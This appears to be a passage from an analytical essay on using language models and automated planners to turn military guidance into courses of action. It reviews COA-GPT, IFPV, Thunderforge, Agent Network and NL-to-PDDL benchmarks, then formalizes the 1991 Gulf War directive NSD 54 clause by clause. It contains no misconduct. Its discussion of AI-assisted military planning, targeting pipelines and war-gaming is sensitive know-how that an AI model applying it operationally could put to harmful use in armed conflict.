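| SOCAP | Named goals, with limits on how to reach them | A commander or staff officer in the design; researchers in the air experiment |
| CADET | Two to 20 tasks | The unit's commander |
| FOX-GA | A score for war game results | Programmers |
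| Deep Green | Sketched options | The commander |
| Critiquers | Objectives listed in a finished plan | The plan's author |
| Best tool at Nellis | Commander's intent, after translation | A commander, then the company's staff |
| 2026 design | Task and purpose taken from an order | The higher headquarters, then a language model |

One reason is that staffs develop courses of action after somebody has turned the political guidance into a mission, and developers automated the slow, detailed work that follows. Tactical results are also easier to calculate. CADET could estimate losses with a published formula that its designers had adjusted to match officers' judgments, but there is no comparable formula for an ally's patience. Park and colleagues explicitly exclude strategy from their design because strategy involves diplomacy and politics.

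Gil and colleagues give a better argument for leaving a factor out: many factors are the same for every course of action. If all the plans use the same allied port, the ally's attitude to the port can't change their ranking. The argument fails when plans differ politically, as they did when one route crossed a neutral country. Staff planners could check for this before a search by asking, for each political concern, whether any plan the program might generate would affect it. If so, the program should treat the concern as a limit or include it in the score.

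That check depends on knowing the concerns, which are usually in the written guidance and not in the database. COA-GPT and the Pentagon's Thunderforge project use language models, which can read such guidance directly.

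## Language models that plan from written guidance

A staff planner can give a language model an order in ordinary prose and ask for a plan without writing a goal condition or an objective function, so formal specification seems unnecessary.

The simplest method is to have the model write the plan itself. Alternatively, the model can translate the written guidance into a formal goal and leave a conventional planning program to find the plan. This adds a step, but people can inspect the formal goal.

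### Plans written directly from prose

COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, is an early example of direct planning. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, excerpts from doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of the units on both sides. The one-sentence mission was to cross a river from west to east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces, and ultimately seize an objective in the top right corner of the map. Within seconds, the model returned a plan with one command for each of the 16 friendly units.

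The researchers still needed a score to compare plans, so they wrote one by hand. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. They list no points for seizing the objective, although that was the mission's final aim. If two plans cross the same bridges and destroy the same enemy units, but one also takes the objective and loses two more friendly units doing so, that plan scores 20 points lower.

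Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 simulated battles for each version of COA-GPT. With text input alone, its plans scored higher on average than those of earlier AI methods. After a person added two standard instructions, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's score. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed a single command throughout the battle, while the other methods could keep adjusting their orders.

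GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the Army is still developing COA-GPT and took it to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), program manager Amar Marathe sees communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle. Leaders can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map as well as by typing.

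A Chinese system from May 2026 divides the planning among programs with separate roles, called agents. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe four:

- The Pathfinder proposes routes that reach the target and avoid threats.
- The Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration.
- The Planner turns the routes and estimates into a timed list of actions for bombers and fighters.
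- The Validator uses fixed rules to check the list for errors in resources and timing, and returns any it finds to the Planner.

The baseline was one language model that wrote the whole plan in a single step. With all the agents, the success rate rose from 72% to 86%. Huang and colleagues report this 14-percentage-point increase as a 19.4% improvement, which is relative to the baseline. They also report a 41.7% cut in operational cost, measured as the average number of aircraft lost, which fell from 2.28 to 1.33.

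Both gains come from simulations against a simple opponent. Against a harder one, which uses a trained model to predict where the aircraft will fly, IFPV's plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote alone. Gemini's plans lost slightly fewer aircraft, however.

Simulation also exposed errors that were hard to see in the written plans. A language model that ranked seven plans from their text placed one fourth, but that plan led to severe losses in simulation and came sixth. Human experts ranked the plans in the same order as the simulation, except that they swapped the top two.

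In every simulation, success meant destroying the opponent's core target. If a commander wrote "disable the command center without widening the war", the planning agents would receive the whole sentence, but a plan that ignored the second half could still get a perfect score because the simulator does not measure whether the war widens. IFPV and COA-GPT therefore both have a formal objective, which is the score the researchers use to evaluate plans. Neither system requires anyone to check that this score matches the commander's written guidance.

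### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon wants to use language models for larger plans than these. In March 2025, its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and software from the defense company Anduril. The first users were to be the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), the unit listed the intended uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment".

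The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes agents that simulate war games and "refine proposed courses of action". Whether a change refines a campaign plan depends on the campaign's political aim.

Agent Network, the options program the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to the fighting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems for developments a commander might act on. The software doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Commanders make the final decision, but they choose from options the software has selected. The announcement concentrates on targeting, but ai.mil, an official Pentagon site, gives the program's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

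Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for a company eBook, claims that AI agents cut planning time by 36%, the best-known performance figure for these systems. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary about the same eBook, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". It says teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. Neither source names the organization, gives the number of teams or explains how anyone judged quality, so the claim is hard to assess and rests on the vendor's word.

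Mission analysis is the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a small experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a staff of 14 students took about five hours to analyze a mission, while two students with AI agents took two hours. Evaluators rated the AI team's briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% when they excluded the slides that needed maps and diagrams. The AI team's mission statement was clearer and more concise.

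The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments. The experimenters traced this to gaps in the agents' instructions, which another language model had written. The rating compared the AI briefing with the human one, so a misreading of the order shared by both teams would have raised the score.

### Two exercises at the War College

In July 2025, the US Army War College ran two exercises with Donovan, a Scale AI product that used the model GPT-4o. In the later one, on 18 July, officers on a staff course played a war game set in the Pacific. One team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this about 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose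 the game. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute it partly to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees.

In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But the students never brought up Taiwan, and Donovan didn't prompt them to. The lead facilitator pointed out the omission at the end.

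Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't make the inferences that unprecedented situations require. The Taiwan exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the students also missed Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models have since surpassed it. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence from both exercises "anecdotal and experiential".

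A fairly simple program could have caught the resource error by checking that the plan needed no more than the force had (*c*(*x*) ≤ *M*, as written earlier), but it would not have noticed the missing island, because a planner cannot tell from a list of ships and aircraft that a political interest has been left out.

### Translating the prose for a solver

A solver enforces every resource limit in its model, which is a good reason to use the language model only as a translator. Researchers usually have it write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In many experiments, the language model receives the domain file and writes the problem file.

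Suppose the order is "clear the outer channel and bring the minesweepers home". The model could write any of these goals:

| Goal | Valid notation? | Does a plan exist? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel clear, and minesweepers home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Channel clear | Yes | Yes | No; the ships may stay at sea |
| Channel clear, minesweepers home, and minesweepers in the channel | Yes | No; the ships can't be in two places | No |
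| Channel clear, and (nothing follows) | No | No | No |

Software can reject the last two goals, but the goal that omits the ships' return passes both checks. Any plan that achieves the full goal also achieves the shorter one, so leaving out a condition cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this kind of error happens. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs, each matching a description with a correct PDDL problem about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms or painting floor tiles. To check a translation, a program converts it and the correct version into networks of objects and facts, adds whatever the goal implies but doesn't state, and tests whether the two networks match.

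Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid notation and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct, so nearly three-quarters of the solvable translations described the wrong problem. Some of these errors were minor. Models often labeled objects with types, a common convention that two of the three domains didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored those labels. Models also had more trouble with descriptions that summarized a situation, such as "invert each stack", than with those that listed every block.

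### Results from 2026

Later models do much better on some tasks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had employees of a software company write 90 goals in plain language, mostly without seeing the formal vocabulary. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of them correctly.

Half the goals, 45 in all, could not be expressed in the available vocabulary, and the correct response was to report that. Each model wrongly supplied a formula for two to four of them. The models made many more such errors before the researchers revised the instructions to list reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and explain how to report such a goal. For military guidance, this instruction could matter more than the choice of model. If the vocabulary for the strait covers ships, mines and batteries but not insurers, a model told to "restore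 commercial confidence" should report the gap instead of substituting "all batteries destroyed".

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to catch wrong translations. After the solver found a plan, a language model compared the formal problem with the original description, and the system had up to three attempts to pass. Translations often passed every check, including the comparison, but matched the correct version less reliably. The main tests used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, but runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. The problem was worst in tasks that involved time and quantities, and almost any military plan involves both. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two different formulas can describe the same goal.

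Translations into temporal logic have a similar gap. The translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. The best of the general models in the comparison, all from 2024, scored 15.4% on the same measure. For example, a translator could write "eventually *G*" where leaders meant "eventually always *G*", and both are well formed.

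These benchmarks do not test the hardest part of the problem. Their designers often start with a formula and generate the prose from it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses fixed templates to turn each object, starting fact and goal into a sentence, so the description contains everything the translator needs. Political guidance is not generated from a formula, and the people who wrote it may never have agreed on one.

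The choice of vocabulary also affects the answer. *PDDLCoder* (2026) cites an argument that experts' hints about how to formalize a description bias the interpretation of ambiguous prose, and its benchmark withholds many of these hints. A staff planner who supplies a list of variables gives the same kind of hint. If the list includes "batteries destroyed" but not "convoys escorted", a translator will tend to read "restore shipping" as an order to strike.

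### Testing the unstated interpretation

A language model that plans from prose has to settle whatever the guidance leaves unspecified. In the earlier coalition example, the programmer settled the governments' dispute by choosing numbers that either government could see and object to. A language model that responds to "restore shipping" with a strike plan also settles the dispute, but leaves no written ranking for them to examine. The model can explain its choice if asked, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the plan.

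The model's interpretation could still be better than a programmer's. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they can often supply expectations that officers leave unsaid, for example, that an army will want a bridge left standing. INSPECT and SOCAP had only the knowledge that programmers entered. But the Small Wars Journal article acknowledges a danger that a well-organized AI draft will hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would have exposed by arguing about them.

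When a language model translates guidance into a formula, people can check the formula by using fixed rules to turn it back into English. Fixed rules are safer than the same model, which might repeat the original order instead of translating the formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses such rules to build a benchmark, for instance by replacing the symbol □ with "always". If a commander ordered that the channel be opened and stay open, but the English version reads "at some time, the channel is open", the commander can see that "and stays open" is missing.

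When the model writes the plan directly, testers have to infer how it interpreted the guidance from the choices in the plan. They could give it the same guidance 100 times in slightly different words. If 60 of the plans call for striking the batteries and 40 for escorting convoys, the guidance is probably ambiguous and should go back to the leaders. Agreement among the plans would prove less, because all 100 could share the same mistake.

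Testers could also offer the model pairs of plans that differ in only two respects, such as deaths and traffic. If the model accepts 30 more deaths for 10 more percentage points of normal traffic but refuses 40, its choices imply that one point is worth between three and four lives, and leaders can say whether they agree. The figure holds only for that guidance and that model, so testers would need to repeat the test after every update to either.

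*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives systems only a prose brief and uses a hidden formal model to determine whether their plans are correct. A broader test could adapt this method to military guidance. Former officials could first record how they rank a set of outcomes, then write a directive that omits part of the ranking. A language model would pass if it chose the plan they ranked highest or asked about the missing part. Some scenarios should omit an important interest, as the War College's did with Taiwan, and others should omit nothing, so that a model can't pass by questioning everything.

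Human staffs should take the same test. Shattuck's company commanders often failed to match their commander's intent, so a model that misreads some directives might still do better than the people it assists. Some directives should come from officials who disagree with one another. These directives have no correct reading, so the model should pass only if it reports the disagreement or returns a plan for each side.

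## One presidential directive translated clause by clause

On 15 January 1991, the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush signed *National Security Directive 54* (1991), which authorized the Gulf War. The directive is three pages long, and the government kept it secret until 1997. Officers often praise its clarity, so translating it into a specification should lose less than translating most guidance would. Officials have also explained in interviews and memoirs what they wanted.

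The directive has 12 numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 2 authorizes military action for four purposes, and paragraph 3 lists missions that the forces "should seek to" carry out to achieve them. Paragraph 4 sets restraints, paragraph 10 adds an aim if Iraq does certain things, and paragraph 12 governs when the war may end. The four purposes translate roughly as follows:

| Wording | Formal version | Variables needed | What is lost |
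|---|---|---|---|
| "immediate, complete and unconditional withdrawal of all Iraqi forces from Kuwait" | From day *T* onward, no Iraqi troops are in Kuwait, and Iraq has received no concessions | Troop numbers, the border, a list of concessions | The value of *T* |
| "restore Kuwait's legitimate government" | From some day onward, the government that Iraq overthrew runs Kuwait | Who governs | Whether it must be back before the war ends |
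| "protect the lives of American citizens abroad" | Keep the expected number of American deaths as low as possible | Deaths and their causes | Whether soldiers count, and how much risk the other aims justify |
| "promote the security and the stability of the Persian Gulf" | Stability is higher on some later date than on 15 January 1991 | No agreed list | The measure, the date and the weights |

### Withdrawal and restoration

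A program can test for complete withdrawal with a troop count and a map. The border was disputed, but a few kilometers hardly matter when an army has occupied the whole country. *Iraq War Fear* (Westervelt, 2003) reports that Saddam Hussein had accused Kuwait of slant drilling to take Iraqi oil. Joseph Stieb's *A Hope, Not a Policy*, a history of American aims in the crisis, notes that US messages before the invasion repeatedly took no position on the border.

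The directive doesn't give the number that "immediate" requires. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout* reports that the president had already relaxed the timing shortly before the deadline. On 22 February, more than five weeks into the war and two days before the ground attack, Bush (1991), in *Remarks on the Persian Gulf Conflict*, announced "specific criteria" for judging Iraq's compliance. A Soviet peace proposal had made such a test necessary.

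"Unconditional" concerns the terms on which the troops leave. In Frontline's *Interview with Secretary of State James Baker*, Baker recalled that Mikhail Gorbachev offered a plan under which Iraq would withdraw and the UN would cancel its resolutions on reparations and on destroying Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons capabilities. Bush refused. A planner whose only goal was to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait would have accepted, because the plan promised that without a ground war. To reject it, the planner also needs the condition that Iraq receives no concessions.

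With that condition added, the formal version keeps most of the sentence's meaning, but it still omits a preference that some officials held. Richard Haass, who handled the region on the National Security Council staff, wrote in August 1990 that a punishing war "would greatly ease the post-war challenge of containing Iraq". If Iraq had withdrawn without a war, it would have kept its army and weapons programs. The program would give a perfect score to such a withdrawal, which Haass and others considered worse than fighting.

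Restoring the government is simpler. The White House's *National Security Directive 45* (1990), signed the previous August, contrasts the legitimate government with "the puppet regime installed by Iraq", so it clearly means the emir's. It is less clear when the condition becomes true. Kuwait City was free on 27 February and the cease-fire began the next morning, but the emir stayed abroad until mid-March. The condition could require the government to be back in the country or only free to return. Both versions are easy to program, but Bush stopped the war too early only under the first.

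### American lives and Gulf stability

The purpose of protecting Americans abroad probably refers to civilians, since paragraph 4 deals with military casualties separately. If it also covered soldiers and meant that none may die, the safest plan would be to keep the army at home. The purpose made more sense in August 1990, when the earlier directive listed it and Iraq was holding Americans hostage. Iraq had released them by January, and the drafters may have just carried the line over.

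The August directive lists "a commitment to" the security and stability of the Gulf, while the January one aims "to promote" them. *Operation Desert Storm* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes the two sets of objectives as identical, but the two wordings would give a program different instructions. A commitment is a promise to keep acting. Promoting stability means increasing it, so the slightest improvement would count as success, but a planner told to increase it as much as possible would never finish. Paragraph 12 nevertheless treats the objective as something that can be "met".

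To measure stability, a programmer would need to know what it consists of. The records that Stieb cites mention eliminating Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, limiting its army, keeping the country in one piece and balancing Iran. Officials wanted a "Goldilocks outcome", in which Iraq could defend itself but not threaten its neighbors. If *m* is Iraq's military strength, that means:

*a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*

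The directive contains neither limit. Its missions only reduce *m*, by destroying Iraq's command system and eliminating the Republican Guard, its best troops. A planner that carried out these missions as thoroughly as possible could push *m* below *a* and leave Iraq unable to resist Iran. Paragraph 9, which recognizes Iraq's territorial integrity, comes closest to a lower limit, but a country whose borders are recognized can still be too weak to defend them.

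The verdict on stability also depends on the date, since the plan would probably pass a test set for 1991 and fail one set for 2003. In March 1991, Iraq's army was in no state to invade anyone. In Frontline's *Interview with National Security Advisor, Brent Scowcroft*, recorded some years later, Scowcroft still considered Saddam a nuisance but no threat to his neighbors as long as the United States stayed alert. But the UN had expected to disarm Iraq within months, and according to PBS that work was still open-ended in mid-1998. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

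### Missions, restraints and the order to stop

One mission was to "preclude Iraqi launch of ballistic missiles against neighboring states and friendly forces". As a strict condition, this means no launches. On 17 January, the day the air campaign began, Fitzwater announced that Iraq had fired on Israel and Saudi Arabia (*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater Confirming Iraqi Missile Attacks*, 1991). A program with the strict condition would have marked the plan as failed that day. Iraq launched 88 modified Scud missiles during the war, and Burr and Richelson report that the coalition had no confirmed kills of mobile Scuds.

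The words "should seek to" support a weaker version, in which the forces keep launches as low as they can. The planner would then need a figure for how many aircraft to divert from other targets to prevent one launch. The directive doesn't rank the missions, although hunting Scuds also served its policy of keeping Israel out of the war.

Another mission was to eliminate the Republican Guard "as an effective fighting force". The Huffington Post's *Desert Storm Turns Twenty* reports that General Calvin Waller, the deputy commander in the Gulf, was amazed that Washington granted a cease-fire when the coalition had destroyed only about half of the Guard's equipment. Whether the mission had succeeded by then depends on whether a force needs more than about half of its equipment to be effective.

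Paragraph 12 makes that less important than it seems. It allows operations to end only once the president has decided that the "objectives set forth in paragraph 2" have been achieved. The Guard appears in paragraph 3, so a program that followed this cross-reference could stop with half the Guard intact, while one that treated every mission as a goal would keep fighting. On 27 February, Bush's advisers discussed taking another day to close off the Iraqi escape route and decided against it.

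In temporal logic, paragraph 12 becomes:

□(*e* → *d*)

Here *e* means that operations end, and *d* means that the president has determined that the four purposes are met. A program can check *d* by asking the president, but to plan toward it, the program has to predict his judgment. The directive omits one of the reasons behind that judgment. Baker and Scowcroft both recalled that the killing of Iraqi soldiers as they fled was one reason for stopping. The restraints in paragraph 4 cover American and coalition casualties, civilians, economic infrastructure and religious sites, but not enemy troops, so a planner that scored plans by them would give the fleeing soldiers' lives no weight.

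Some limits can be translated for a machine planner. Paragraph 2 authorizes "conventional" forces, so a programmer can remove every nuclear strike from the set of possible actions.

### If Iraq burned the oil fields

Paragraph 10 names three triggers. If Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the United States or its partners, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, replacing Iraq's leadership "shall become an explicit objective of the United States". With *w*, *t* and *o* for the triggers and *ℓ* for a new leadership, the rule is:

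if *w* ∨ *t* ∨ *o*, add *ℓ* to the objectives

The symbol ∨ means "or". Unlike most goal conditions, which describe the world, this rule describes a change in the specification itself. Lykke's model has no such rule for revising ends, and this one looks easy to program.

Retreating Iraqi troops then blew up and set fire to many of the oil fields. Westervelt puts the spill at more than 30 million barrels. On any ordinary reading of "destroy", *o* was true, though a programmer could have defined the word so strictly that a field with repairable wells didn't count.

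The planner's next step depends on where the programmer puts *ℓ*. If *ℓ* joins the four purposes in paragraph 2, the war can't end on 28 February, because Saddam is still in power, and the planner searches for a way to remove him. It would probably propose an advance on Baghdad, unless another limit ruled that out and left it with no plan.

A second programmer might notice that replacing the leadership becomes an objective "of the United States", while under paragraph 12 the end of the fighting depends only on paragraph 2. In that version, the army can stop on 28 February with *ℓ* unfulfilled and the government can pursue it through sanctions or covert action, so even a literal reading doesn't require a march on Baghdad.

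The clause applies to Iraq's "current leadership", another undefined term. The Middle East Intelligence Bulletin (2001), from an advocacy group, quotes a National Security Council aide as saying in the last days of the war, "Our policy is to get rid of Saddam Hussein, not his regime". If a general had seized power, *ℓ* would have been true by the aide's definition but false if "leadership" meant the whole Baathist system. The difference mattered in practice because American intelligence analysts expected a successor to resume the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction.

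### A threat, an option or an abandoned aim

Burr and Richelson observe that the United States decided not to try to replace the regime despite the fires. The possible explanations would each require a different program:

| Reading | What the program should do when the wells burn |
|---|---|
| An aim | Add *ℓ* and search for plans that achieve it |
| A threat | Record that the threat failed, and leave the objectives alone |
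| An option | Ask the president whether to add *ℓ* |
| An aim later dropped | Add *ℓ*, then remove it when the president says so |

The case for a threat starts with a letter Bush wrote to Saddam ten days earlier. Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*, released the text on 12 January. In it, Bush warns against almost the same three acts, which suggests that paragraph 10 was drafted with the warning in mind. But he threatens only "a terrible price" and doesn't mention replacing Iraq's leaders. By his own account, Baker did tell Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva that if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction on American forces, the United States would make eliminating the regime a goal. He doesn't mention saying the same about the oil fields.

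Iraq used no chemical weapons against the coalition, but it burned the wells. This is consistent with the specific threat having worked and the vague one having failed, but it's only one war. Baker had also told Aziz that the United States had the means to take vengeance, and Iraq may have feared that vengeance more than a change of war aims.

A program that carries out threats automatically has an advantage over a president, who can back down. Suppose the fires would cost the United States 20 units, and that removing the leadership afterward would cost it 6 more than it gained. A president who is free to choose won't do it, and Iraq, knowing this, burns the wells with probability 0.9. If an automatic rule lowered that probability to 0.5, the expected costs would be:

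free to choose: 0.9 × 20 = 18

automatic rule: 0.5 × (20 + 6) = 13

The rule is worth having in advance, although the president would regret it once the wells were on fire. If the rule lowered the probability only to 0.8, the expected cost would be 20.8, and the president would do better without it. The rule can deter Iraq only if Iraq knows about it, and the directive was top secret, so paragraph 10 couldn't deter anyone by itself. At most, it committed the administration internally to a threat that Baker had made aloud.

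The wording of paragraph 10 counts against reading the clause as an option, although Baker's recollection also supports that reading. He called removing the regime "one thing we would consider doing". But the clause uses "shall become" about the leadership, and in the next sentence Bush writes that he wants "to preserve the option" of further punitive actions. The drafters could have used similar wording about the leadership if they had meant an option.

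Stieb's account counts against the remaining possibility, that Bush meant it and changed his mind. Bush had reasons to change it, since an occupation might have met guerrilla resistance, split the coalition and broken up Iraq to Iran's benefit, and he expected Saddam's own generals to overthrow him anyway. But Stieb shows that officials held these views before the war and had already rejected regime change as a direct aim. They hoped for Saddam's fall and wanted to encourage it, so the administration seems to have had no firm aim to abandon.

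The participants denied that removing Saddam had ever been an objective. *Answers from President Bush for U.S. News and World Report book* (Bush, 1991), a draft from that September, says that marching into Baghdad "was never an objective that I entertained". Scowcroft said much the same about getting Saddam. By then Saddam had survived, so it was convenient to deny having tried to remove him, and the directive was still secret, so readers couldn't check Bush's answer against it. His answer is also consistent with paragraph 10, because a leader can fall without a foreign army in the capital.

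Most likely, paragraph 10 backed up a warning and Bush never felt bound to carry it out. Baker and Scowcroft don't mention the clause or the fires when they describe the decision to stop, which would be odd if their government had just adopted a new war aim. Paul Wolfowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, made a similar distinction between intentions and threats. When General Schwarzkopf told the press that going to Baghdad was not going to happen, Wolfowitz agreed that it probably wasn't but thought it foolhardy to tell the Iraqis. Minutes showing that advisers weighed paragraph 10 after the wells caught fire could still overturn this explanation.

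### Kinds of loss

The losses fall into five kinds, which differ in how easily anyone would notice them:

| Kind | In the directive | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | "Effective fighting force", "current leadership", "stability" | The programmer has no test to enter |
| Missing time limits | How soon is "immediate", and how long stability must last | The slot for a date is empty |
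| Missing priorities | Weakening Iraq's government against keeping Iraq whole | Two plans each do better on one aim |
| Unstated limits | The killing of fleeing soldiers; the occupation of Iraq | Somebody sees a plan that breaks the limit |
| Sentences that don't describe a goal | The authorization to use force; paragraph 10, if it was a threat | Somebody knows why the sentence is there |

Software can find the first two kinds by itself, much as INSPECT found empty slots in air plans. Missing priorities become apparent during the search for a plan. For example, the directive asks the forces to weaken popular support for Saddam's government and also commits the United States to Iraq's existing borders. Those aims conflicted when Shia and Kurdish rebels rose up after the cease-fire and Washington feared that Iraq would break apart.

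Unstated limits are harder to find, because a plan that violates one can pass every check. Staff planners could look for these limits by showing leaders the plans a program produces and asking what is wrong with each one. For example, a plan to advance on Baghdad would have drawn objections from nearly everyone present.

The last kind of sentence is easy to overlook because it looks like the others, but it doesn't describe a result for the armed forces to achieve. "I hereby authorize military actions" gives permission, so a programmer should encode it by adding actions to the set the planner may use. If the programmer entered it as a goal, the planner would bomb Iraq even if Saddam had pulled out of Kuwait on 16 January. Paragraph 1 justifies the war, the UN resolutions listed in paragraph 2 supply its legal basis, and paragraph 11 tells government departments to prepare measures to stabilize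 energy prices.

To translate paragraph 10, the programmer would have to ask the president whether he meant it. If he answered that it was only a threat, the specification would record that the United States was bluffing, and if it leaked, Iraq would learn that it could burn the wells without losing its leadership.
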